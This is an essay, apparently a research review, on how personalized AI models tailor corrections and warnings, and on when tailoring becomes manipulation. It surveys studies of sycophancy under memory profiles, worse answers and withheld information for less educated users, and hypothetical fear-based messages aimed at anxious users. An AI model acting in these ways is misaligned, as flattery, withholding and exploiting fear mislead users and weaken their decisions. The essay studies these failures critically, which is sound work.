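Models can give less accurate corrections to the people who may need them most. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models performed worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. A user who gets a vague answer for this reason can't tell that someone else got a fuller one.

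The newer tests by Weeber and colleagues also found differences between groups, though the direction often depended on the cue about the user. When models judged medical claims, their answers to non-binary users could be more than 5 percentage points less accurate than their answers to men. When the prompt stated the user's age, models advised older users to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often than younger users. Doctors had checked that the right answers did not depend on the user's demographics.

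Other medical questions do call for different answers, so fair treatment can't mean giving everyone the same warning. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in women, although they may not signal an emergency for most men. An assistant that uses a woman's sex to recognize that danger is tailoring to her circumstances, but one that judges a claim about vaccines less accurately because of her sex is making a mistake.

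A profile can also change how cautious a model is. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) measured how often models refused unsafe requests and how useful they were on other tasks, with and without a statement of the user's identity. Most identities made Llama 2 slightly safer and Llama 3.1 less useful. Stating any identity made GPT-3.5 less useful but GPT-4o more useful. Describing the user as a minor typically increased refusals across models, and describing the user as non-binary tended to reduce them.

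These models are all old now, and their successors may behave differently. But the results show that developers have to measure safety and usefulness for each new model and each group, because a profile that makes one model more careful could make another less helpful without making it any safer.

Leaving irrelevant demographic facts out of the prompt can solve only part of the problem. In Weeber and colleagues' tests, real people's past conversations led to significant differences in nine of 24 combinations, even though the conversations never stated the person's gender, ethnicity or age.

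### Agreement where a correction was needed

An assistant can also fail to correct a user because it agrees with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Models do this even when they know nothing about the user, but a profile gives them more information about what the user would like to hear.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, based on posts to a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each description ended by asking whether the writer was wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer had made a mistake.

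The models answered without any information about a user, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile drawn from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without user information | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
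| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the conversations it summarized did. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since adding unrelated conversations made up by a language model also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

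In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted only cases where the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction, so justified agreement did not count as flattery. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised this failure rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference to the rate.

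On average, the profile had almost the same effect on high-stakes claims as on medium-stakes ones. The models also failed most often to challenge the users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement. Without a profile, they left 34.2% of these users' messages unchallenged, compared with 14.0% for the most open users.

This failure could cancel the benefit of tailoring. Suppose a correction lowers a false belief by 10 points and a profile makes it 0.43 points more effective, the average gain in the political experiments. If the profile also stops the assistant from correcting 7 in every 100 users, the average effect falls by about 0.7 points, more than the gain. The loss would be about 2.1 points at GPT-4o Mini's rate but only 0.03 at Claude Opus 4.6's. The comparison is rough because it combines different models and tasks. The models in the political experiments were also instructed to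 argue against the user, whereas an ordinary assistant first has to decide whether to disagree.

Other evidence suggests that personalization can make a model more willing to disagree. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared answers from nine models with and without a description of the user. On personal advice, a judge model found the personalized answer more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%, so the personalized answers usually challenged that view more. In debates, however, the models became more open to the user's position with personalization. On factual questions, personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy.

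Differences in experimental design may explain much of the disagreement. Kelley and Riedl assigned user descriptions at random and did not tell the models how to use them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit the user in the profile, and found that someone else's profile had little effect. Jain and colleagues used real profiles and told the models to personalize. Flattery seems most likely when the profile is relevant to the disagreement and the developer has told the model to use it, and both conditions are common in assistants with memory.

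The extra hedging could weaken a correction even if the facts stay the same. In case B, the assistant might describe the vaccine trials accurately but express so much sympathy for the user's doubt that the user takes it as agreement. Kelley and Riedl raise this possibility but did not test how people read the answers.

Training a model to be warm carries a similar risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warm models had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models when users stated a false belief. The study changed the models themselves, so it does not measure the effect of a profile. But it is a reason to be cautious about softening the tone for an anxious user, because the answer may also be less accurate.

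An assistant with memory can also be wrong about what the user has told it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, includes questions about things the user never told the assistant. A user might say, "As I mentioned, my doctor said ibuprofen was fine with my warfarin." If the assistant has no record of this but responds as if it did, the user may wrongly believe it has taken the doctor's advice into account.

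Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose leaving out the profile, or summarizing it differently, when the task calls for a factual correction, but they did not test either change. They did find that putting a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect on the failure rate from 6.97 points to 3.87, which suggests that the profile's position in the prompt matters.

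Telling a model to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer may help a little. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the personalized answer 43.3% of the time and the plain one 40.6% with this instruction, a better result for personalization than with the ordinary instruction. But people can also prefer a flattering answer, so the result doesn't show that the instruction reduced flattery.

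### Reliance on the assistant

A user who relies on an assistant may stop checking its corrections, whether or not the assistant has a profile of them. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Repeated use changed their attitudes more consistently than personalization did. With each session, they felt closer to the chatbot (d = 0.19) and found it more competent (d = 0.15) and more useful (d = 0.12). These increases did not differ significantly between the chatbots with personal information and the one without.

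After the first session, personalization had made participants less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions, compared with the plain version (d = −0.35 for the chatbot with memory and −0.41 for the one with survey answers). The memory chatbot had no memories at that point, only instructions to personalize, so those instructions may have put people off by themselves.

Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group. By the fifth session, that group had closed an estimated half or so of its initial gap. A single-session experiment could therefore underestimate how persuasive a personalized assistant becomes with use.

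Memory also had some effects that could increase reliance. Participants with the memory chatbot increased their personal disclosures faster than the plain group did (d = 0.08 per session). They also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a task about new uses for a household object (d = 0.17). The researchers had not planned these two analyses, so the results need confirmation. Neither personalized group accepted more impossible suggestions, which would have been clearer evidence of overreliance.

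The trial is also relevant to warnings that send people to an expert, such as the advice in case A to ask a pharmacist. By the end, participants with the plain or memory chatbot felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Participants whose chatbot had their survey answers did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so replaces human advisers less easily. Relationship advice is very different from drug safety, but an assistant that makes people reluctant to ask a pharmacist would weaken its own warning.

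In an earlier experiment, described in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) built an AI that learned from one person's judgments of which tweets were accurate and predicted how that person would judge other tweets. The AI had no outside knowledge of whether the tweets were true, but seeing its predictions swayed people's judgments, and the influence grew over time. The researchers also found a way to reduce this influence.

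The influence disappeared when people gave reasons for their judgments. An assistant could likewise ask users why they believe something before it corrects them.

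## When does tailored influence become manipulation?

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option. But a lot of influence falls between the two, and much of it is harmless. Few people would call it manipulation to dress well for a job interview, even though one day's clothes can't really justify the impression the candidate hopes to make. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* describes a less comfortable case, in which a mental health assistant appeals to social stereotypes to influence its patients. This also falls between persuasion and coercion, but that alone doesn't show that it is manipulation.

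*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), by the philosopher Robert Noggle, surveys accounts of what makes influence manipulative. Some accounts focus on how the influence affects a person's thinking, some on secrecy, and some on the influencer's attitude. A developer who accepted one account might therefore fix something that doesn't matter under the others.

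### Bypassing reason and inducing mistakes

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason is intuitive, but taken literally it leaves out nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would clearly fit the definition if they worked as well as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and heightening a fear that someone already has, and none of them shuts out the person's reasoning completely.

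A looser definition counts any influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation. This includes guilt trips, but also graphic portrayals of what smoking does to the body, which are not obviously manipulative even if they tell smokers nothing new. One could reply that emotion is often part of good reasoning, so only some emotional appeals bypass reason. But then the definition is not enough to identify which appeals are manipulative.

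Noggle offered a standard for distinguishing manipulation from other kinds of influence in a 1996 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The standard rests on ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by planting false beliefs and stirring up unwarranted suspicions. A guilt trip is manipulative if it produces more guilt than the person deserves, but a fair reproach is not.

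Philosophers call this a trickery account, and they disagree about whose standard determines whether the induced mental state is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. In other versions, the state must actually be faulty. These versions are easier to apply to an assistant, because we can compare a frightening message with the medical evidence without asking how frightened the assistant thinks the user should be.

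Nagging is a problem for both versions. A teenager who nags a parent into buying a new phone causes no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 book tries to cover such cases by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's better judgment. Some worn-down parents may do this, but others reasonably decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone. Another solution is to accept that manipulation comes in two forms, trickery and pressure. Assistants with memory could use pressure too, for instance by bringing up a vaccine in every chat until the user gives in.

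### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats secrecy as the central fault in manipulation, which it defines as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their decision.

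Their argument starts from how people feel after being coerced or manipulated. Victims of coercion resent the constraint, but they knew about it at the time. People who discover they were manipulated feel played, because they had misunderstood their own motives. Once people know that somebody is trying to influence them, they can take that into account like any other fact about the situation.

Susser and colleagues developed the account with online services in mind. These services can detect a person's fears and adjust what they show in response, and they become so familiar that people stop noticing them. One of the paper's examples resembles case C. A psychiatrist's advertisement on a health website is probably harmless. Even with the same text, it becomes manipulative if the advertiser shows it to people it suspects of having depression, and only at the times of day when it thinks they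 feel worst.

The usual objection is that some manipulation happens in full view. *(Online) Manipulation*, by the philosopher Klenk, collects several examples. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. His tactic is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that she will lose a promotion. Klenk adds a marketing expert who knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

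Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That is hard to believe of the father, who doesn't need to hide his strategy because his daughter would feel guilty even if she understood it. The account also makes disclosure look like too easy a remedy. If secrecy were the only thing wrong with manipulation, it would be acceptable for an assistant to frighten anxious users to any degree, provided it told them first.

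### Indifference and too little reflection

Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On this account, people manipulate if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. They would have used the same method even if it had revealed none of those reasons. This covers the father's guilt trip as well as the hidden advertisement. Klenk first called such influence "careless" but now calls the account the "indifference view" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" suggested lazy people rather than cunning ones. Someone can plan every detail of a scheme and still be indifferent to the victim's reasons.

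The definition is deliberately broad, and Klenk uses the term descriptively, so calling an act manipulative does not yet condemn it. For example, parents who distract a small child instead of explaining something count as manipulative, but Klenk suspects that this is often permissible.

A harder case is a persuader that gives good reasons only because they work. In part of the political research by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model picked whichever reply it predicted would change the person's opinion most, whether or not that reply gave a good reason. But suppose the chosen replies contained only accurate and relevant facts. By most standards this would be rational persuasion, but on the indifference view it would be manipulation. A defender of that view could say that the user was lucky, because the same rule would have picked a false or frightening reply if that had seemed more effective.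 That is a fair criticism of the system, but it is odd to call an accurate and relevant message manipulative because of what the system might have sent instead.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) argues that influence is manipulative when it doesn't "sufficiently" involve people's ability to reflect, and that it is more manipulative the further it falls short. How much is sufficient depends on the situation. A passenger who warns a driver of an imminent crash isn't manipulating the driver, even though the driver has no time to reflect. A mortgage advertisement that rushed people in the same way would be manipulative.

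This account allows for degrees of manipulation, which suits tailored messages. It makes sense to call a mostly informative warning slightly manipulative if one sentence plays on the reader's anxiety. As a practical sign of manipulation, Sunstein adds that people often feel justifiably betrayed when they look back.

But Sunstein concedes in a footnote that the definition may miss some cases. People rightly form some judgments automatically, such as a liking for a food. A friend who uses vivid pictures to change that liking may be manipulating them, even though the judgment never called for reflection. Klenk objects that the definition covers too much, since plenty of influence makes no attempt to engage reflection and is still not manipulative. We also can't apply the word "sufficiently" without already having a view about how much reflection one person owes another.

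### The three cases compared

The table applies these accounts to the warfarin warning (case A), the answer to a doubt about how fast developers tested a vaccine (case B), and the message that frightens an anxious user by describing a patient struggling to breathe (case C).

| Manipulation as | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason completely | No | No | No, because the user can still think about the message |
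| Any non-rational influence | No | No | Yes |
| Inducing mistakes | No | No | Yes, if the fear exceeds the danger or distracts from the user's question |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes, if the user can't easily tell why the message is so frightening |
| Indifference to reasons | No, if the aim is to show the user the risk | No, if the assistant chose the facts because they answer the doubt | Yes, if it chose the scene only because fear works on anxious people |
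| Too little reflection | No | No | Yes, to the extent that fear crowds out thought |

The accounts largely agree about the cases as described, but they disagree when small details change. Suppose the assistant in case A steers the user toward another painkiller without mentioning warfarin. The user makes a sensible choice and forms no false belief, so on Noggle's account nothing has gone wrong. The influence is hidden, but it exploits a medical weakness rather than a weakness in the user's decision-making, so it doesn't clearly meet Susser and colleagues' definition. On the indifference view it may well be manipulative, because the assistant had an excellent reason to give and didn't care whether the user learned it. Knowing that reason could keep the user from taking ibuprofen for a later headache and having a bleed.

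Case B can also become manipulative if the assistant answers the doubt about speed with accurate facts but leaves out a real weakness in the trials, such as a short follow-up period. Tailoring to reasons makes this easier, because the assistant knows which facts the user is looking for and which ones might revive the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even purely informative influence can be manipulative in its choice of information.

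The message in case C is objectionable on most of the accounts, but for different reasons, so the change that would clear the assistant depends on the account. Telling the user about the tactic would remove the secrecy but not the excessive fear. If the disease were much more dangerous, the fear might be appropriate, but the assistant could still have chosen the scene for the wrong reason.

This is why Barnhill, in later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends spending less effort on defining manipulation. For many practical purposes, it is enough to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that no definition will ever fit because manipulation is a cluster of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree. Either approach suits case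 C, where the assistant uses the user's anxiety, conceals that it is doing so and leaves the user's question unanswered, each of which would be a fault by itself.

### When fear fits the danger

The hardest messages to judge are true ones with an emotional appeal chosen for a particular person. Fear can be a proper response to danger, and someone who feels none after learning that a painkiller could make them bleed probably hasn't understood the warning. So a message isn't manipulative just because it appeals to emotion or because the appeal works.

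Noggle's account gives the most useful test: whether the message brings the person's fear closer to what the danger warrants. Suppose we rate fear from 0 to 10, and the disease in case C warrants a 5. A complacent user starts at 2 and an anxious user at 6. The scene with the struggling patient raises the complacent user's fear by 3 points, to the right level. It affects the anxious user more strongly, raising their fear by 4 points to 10, so the same true story distorts their view of the danger.

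A system designed to have the greatest effect would send the scene to the anxious user, where its effect is 4 rather than 3. One designed to produce fitting emotions would send it to the complacent user and write more calmly to the anxious one. Nobody can measure warranted fear this precisely, but the example shows what is wrong with the rule in case C. The assistant picks the frightening version because the user is easily frightened, even though that is a reason to avoid it.

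The user may, however, be anxious about the vaccine rather than the disease. The frightening scene might then get the user vaccinated by making one exaggerated fear outweigh another. Describing the trials, as in case B, could lead to the same decision by reducing the mistaken fear of the vaccine, and it would give the user an answer if the doubt came back.

A true story can mislead readers about how common something is. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) write in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that fearmongering includes exaggerating minor dangers through repetition and treating isolated incidents as trends. The message in case C opens and ends with the same scene of the patient. If one infected person in 1,000 becomes that ill, a reader who isn't given that figure may overestimate the risk, even though every sentence is accurate. Stating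 the figure beside the story would help, but an anxious reader may remember only the story.

The test also applies to comfort. An assistant that softens the warning in case A because it notices the user is anxious is also making an emotional appeal. Gentle wording is tailoring for comprehension if it helps the user take in the risk. But if it reassures them so much that they take ibuprofen with warfarin, the assistant has left them less afraid than they should be, which is as much a mistake as making them too afraid.

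### The argument that no message is neutral

Defenders of tailoring can reply that every message favors some readers and some conclusions. A well-known version of this argument comes from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice that steer them without forbidding anything. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to surgery when they hear the first. The surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and even giving both figures means putting one first, so it can seem strange to object when the surgeon chooses the framing deliberately.

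The same is true of generic corrections and warnings. A vaccine page that opens with a patient's story will frighten anxious readers more than calm ones. A page of trial statistics will suit people who are comfortable with numbers but lose many others. Somebody made those choices too, perhaps for an imagined average reader who resembles the author.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument that some influence is inevitable with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, the fact that every message has some unintended influence doesn't excuse one that deliberately exploits a reader's weakness.

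The comparison is imperfect because Jones harms his rival for his own benefit, while an assistant may be trying to help. But even if Jones meant well and pushed a stranger off at the stop he thought best for them, he would have to justify the push itself, and he couldn't do that by pointing out how crowded the train was.

The argument does defeat the objection that a generic message leaves people alone while a tailored one interferes with them. A developer who knows that a generic page confuses weak readers, and keeps it anyway, has also made a choice that affects them. El-Sayed and colleagues go further than most, holding that giving someone arguments in a language they don't speak, or in technical terms they can't follow, is not rational persuasion and can be disguised manipulation. On that view, persuading people properly requires some tailoring for comprehension.

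But having to choose some wording doesn't justify every way of choosing it. A surgeon could pick the wording that patients understand best or the one that gets the most patients to consent, and only the first choice is easy to defend. The surgeon could also give both figures, saying that of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die, which probably reduces the effect of framing on the decision. How the wording is chosen matters more when an assistant has a user profile, because the assistant can target one reader's weaknesses in a way that the author of a leaflet can't.

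### Autonomy and failed manipulation

The most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy. Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence means being able to think through a choice, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means that people would endorse their values and goals as their own if they reflected on them. They must be able to reflect in this way, but they don't have to do it for every decision. Manipulation can therefore harm people by leading them toward goals they have not chosen or by making them act for reasons that are not really theirs.

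The second harm is the more likely one in case C. The user may get vaccinated, which may well be in their interest, but out of fear that the assistant stirred up. The doubt they raised is still unanswered. In case B, the same decision would rest on an answer to the user's question. Case A shows that a profile can also support autonomy. A person who wants relief from knee pain without a dangerous bleed can't pursue that goal competently if they don't know that the two drugs interact.

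The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much about why manipulation is wrong, because manipulators usually let their victims make their own choices and often depend on their doing so. She also argues that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since much of courtship involves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply to the first point. False information may leave people's values and reasoning powers intact, but it makes them less able to achieve the goals they have chosen, which we can reasonably count as a loss of autonomy. A reply to the second is that the manipulation people welcome in courtship may not be wrongful.

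Another explanation is that manipulation is wrong because it treats a person like a device to be operated. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it has the desired effect. Massimo Renzo refines this view by pointing out that manipulators use their victims' capacity for choice for their own ends rather than disabling it.

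This difference matters when manipulation fails. Klenk imagines a car salesperson who appeals to a buyer's pride by mentioning how impressed the buyer's colleagues will be. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesperson is no longer manipulating the buyer once the buyer sees through the tactic, even though the salesperson's behavior hasn't changed. Klenk finds this implausible. Klenk also worries that the view suggests victims are partly at fault for failing to notice manipulation, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the companies responsible.

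The objection is not quite fair to Susser and colleagues, who write that the attempt to hide an influence is what matters, and that only its success depends on the target staying unaware. Saying that an assistant manipulated a user usually implies that it worked, but its behavior can be manipulative even if it fails, just as a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

Small measured effects do not refute a charge of manipulation. In the largest political experiments, giving chatbots a user profile made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, but that figure measures how far opinions moved, not how the models tried to move them. An assistant that tried to frighten anxious users but never changed their decisions would still have treated them as devices to operate. The autonomy explanation has trouble with this case because the users' decisions remained their own, and Mills's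 explanation fits it better.

A large effect doesn't prove manipulation either. The debunking conversations by Costello and colleagues had one of the biggest effects in this field but seem to have worked mainly by presenting evidence. Effect sizes are relevant to judging how much harm a manipulative practice does and how urgently someone should stop it.

### Accounts written for AI

Most accounts of manipulation assume a manipulator with intentions, and it is unclear whether an assistant has any. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulative agents. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

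- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information
- it is likely to damage the independence or quality of the user's decision-making

Rationally persuasive outputs meet the first condition, but they work through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Daniel Susser co-wrote the paper, yet its definition requires neither secrecy nor intention, which were both central to the 2019 account.

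The third condition matters because the second also covers harmless advice. People use a mental shortcut when they trust a pharmacist without checking the research, and an assistant that says "ask your pharmacist" relies on that shortcut without making anyone's decision worse. In case C, by contrast, the assistant is likely to make the user's decision worse as well as easier to influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give nearly the same example, of an anxious person who is more easily manipulated by fearmongering. They also acknowledge that real messages often mix the two kinds of persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

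They separate the harm in the process of persuasion from the harm in its outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, even if the result is good, while rational persuasion can lead to a harmful outcome without harming the process. Someone might give a parent excellent reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An assistant makes the same kind of error if it gives a user on warfarin sound general advice about ibuprofen. It hasn't manipulated the user, but that user may be in more danger than the one in case C.

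El-Sayed and colleagues rank six mechanisms of AI persuasion by how likely they are to damage the process. Deception and openly manipulative strategies such as gaslighting and threats rank highest. Personalization ranks lowest because, they argue, fitting good arguments to a person does not harm that person's autonomy. An assistant recommending the train could mention its speed to someone in a hurry and its low emissions to someone worried about the climate. Sometimes an assistant even has a responsibility to tailor its arguments, as when someone with a history of burnout needs reasons to take a break.

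That is convincing for tailoring to reasons and circumstances. But the same category includes tailoring to a user's psychological profile, and the paper's example is sending frightening messages to highly neurotic people. El-Sayed and colleagues say that personalization can make manipulative strategies more effective, and they present the ranking as a rough guide to which problems to tackle first. Even so, a developer who followed it could give the lowest priority to the category that contains case C. Giving tailoring to psychological traits its own place in the ranking would avoid this.

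Defining manipulation by outputs leaves open who is responsible for it. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk of unwitting manipulation, where nobody intends harm. Case C could easily arise this way. If a developer trained a model on records of which messages changed people's minds, the model could learn that fear works on users who write anxiously, even if nobody decided to exploit their anxiety.

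The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to think about manipulation by machines. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it does and machines therefore can't manipulate. Some philosophers prefer a middle position, on which machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert influence that is "manipulation-like". Others blame designers for taking too little care to keep the system from influencing people manipulatively. We can also apply Klenk's account directly to the system, by checking whether it operates with any regard for the user's reasons.

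Requiring conscious intention would be a poor choice for assistants because it would excuse what may be the most likely form of case C. The output definition is better for judging a single message, since a reader can compare the message with the facts and the user's question. To judge how a developer built the assistant, the indifference view is better. A developer who rewards a model for changing beliefs without checking how it changes them has shown no concern for users' reasons, even if most of the messages are accurate and fair.

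## Do a good aim, consent or disclosure make tailoring acceptable?

A developer whose assistant adapts its messages to users' fears or personalities can argue that the messages are true and good for the people who read them, that users agreed to the tailoring, or that the assistant tells users about it. These defenses are much stronger for tailoring to reasons and circumstances than to traits.

### Good aims and paternalism

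The defense of tailoring based on good aims starts with beneficence, the duty to help people when doing so requires little sacrifice. A developer fails in that duty if its assistant has a record that a user takes warfarin but recommends ibuprofen without warning of the bleeding risk. A defender of tailoring can then ask why the duty should stop at stating plain facts. If a more frightening warning would prevent more bleeds, insisting on a calm one seems to put manners ahead of health.

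The best-known version of this idea comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. They argue that because people make predictable mistakes, it is acceptable to steer them toward what would make them better off by their own judgment, as long as they can easily choose otherwise. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level and still let people buy cake. They call this libertarian paternalism, where paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. An assistant with a user profile could go further by finding out which nudges work on which person.

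But the standard "by their own lights" is hard to apply to a correction, because a correction changes the opinions people would use to judge it. Moving the fruit doesn't change people's opinions of fruit and cake, so we can ask them afterward whether they are glad it was moved. If the frightening message in case C works, the user will probably approve of having been persuaded to get the vaccine, but someone frightened into refusing it would approve just as sincerely. A better check is whether the user would have agreed to the method beforehand. The user in case C wanted to know whether the developers had rushed the trials, and is unlikely to have agreed to a frightening story in place of an answer.

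Opponents of paternalism object to the aim as well as the method. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not enough reason to force them to do anything, though it is a good reason to argue or plead with them. He gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the man doesn't know it will collapse and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. But if the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

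Taking ibuprofen with warfarin is like crossing the risky bridge. By the earlier estimate, taking the two together for a week causes one extra bleed per 1,900 people, and someone in severe pain might reasonably accept that risk. A warning that states the risk is barely paternalistic, because it leaves the decision to the user. A warning designed to be as frightening as possible is more paternalistic, because its designer has already decided what the user should do.

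Mill's argument has less force when a false belief endangers other people. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether conversations with an AI could improve attitudes toward Jews as well as weaken belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. Debunking such a theory protects people other than the user, as does vaccination against a contagious disease. Protecting others can justify more pressure than the user's own good can, but only as much as that protection requires. Evidence seems to have produced most of the effect in the debunking experiments, so a developer can't claim that appealing to the user's anxieties is also necessary.

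### Who decides what counts as an error?

A good aim also leaves open who may act on it. Some assistants have more than a billion users, and the company behind each one decides which of its users' beliefs need correcting. If one user in a thousand mentions a disputed claim, the company's decision about that claim reaches a million people. A mistaken decision would push them all in the same direction, whereas a million separate advisers would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

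AI's influence is large enough to matter outside surveys. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to, and that ongoing relationships with users could make them more persuasive.

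Another problem with tailoring is that only the sender and the recipient see each message. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, point out that this lets a political party make contradictory promises to different voters. Opponents can't dispute a promise they have never seen. An assistant could tell one user that a side effect is "very rare" and another that it is "a known problem", and neither would know that the other had been told something different.

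Public corrections can be wrong too, but other people can catch the errors. In March 2020, the World Health Organization posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". By July, 239 scientists had backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognize airborne spread, and the post became a standard example of a mistaken correction. If an assistant had made the same claim in millions of private conversations, in different words each time, critics would have had no single statement to quote.

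Even a company that sticks to accepted facts depends on whoever establishes them. The psychologist Tom Stafford defends fact-based persuasion by AI, but in *Language models are persuasive* he takes seriously the worry that people who want to influence models will try to capture the institutions that produce facts. He expects this to corrupt the supply of facts only partly. Even partial corruption is a reason to keep corrections where outsiders can challenge them.

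Defenders can reply that good teachers tailor their corrections all the time. A pupil who thinks heavy objects fall faster because a stone lands before a feather needs to hear about air resistance, while one who thinks so because heavier things "pull harder" needs a different explanation. Nobody accuses the teacher of manipulation or asks for a public record of each conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation on the grounds that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject.

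The comparison with teachers is a good defense of tailoring to reasons, and it shows that a message isn't suspect just because it differs from person to person. But it doesn't remove the objection from power. A teacher has perhaps 30 pupils, who also have textbooks, parents and other teachers. Pupils can compare notes, and a clever one can show in front of the class that the teacher is wrong. Teachers also give their reasons slowly enough for pupils to inspect them. An assistant that makes 20 factual claims in nine minutes gives reasons faster than most people can check them.

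A developer could meet part of the objection by publishing the assistant's general answers on disputed subjects, with the evidence for them. The assistant would then choose which parts to use for each user, but its conclusions and facts would have to match the published ones. Critics could challenge these answers, and users could compare them with what they were told. This would work for case B, where the assistant picks the facts about speed from a longer account of the trials, but it would not excuse case C, because users couldn't tell from a published answer why one of them got the frightening story.

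### What users agree to when they turn on memory

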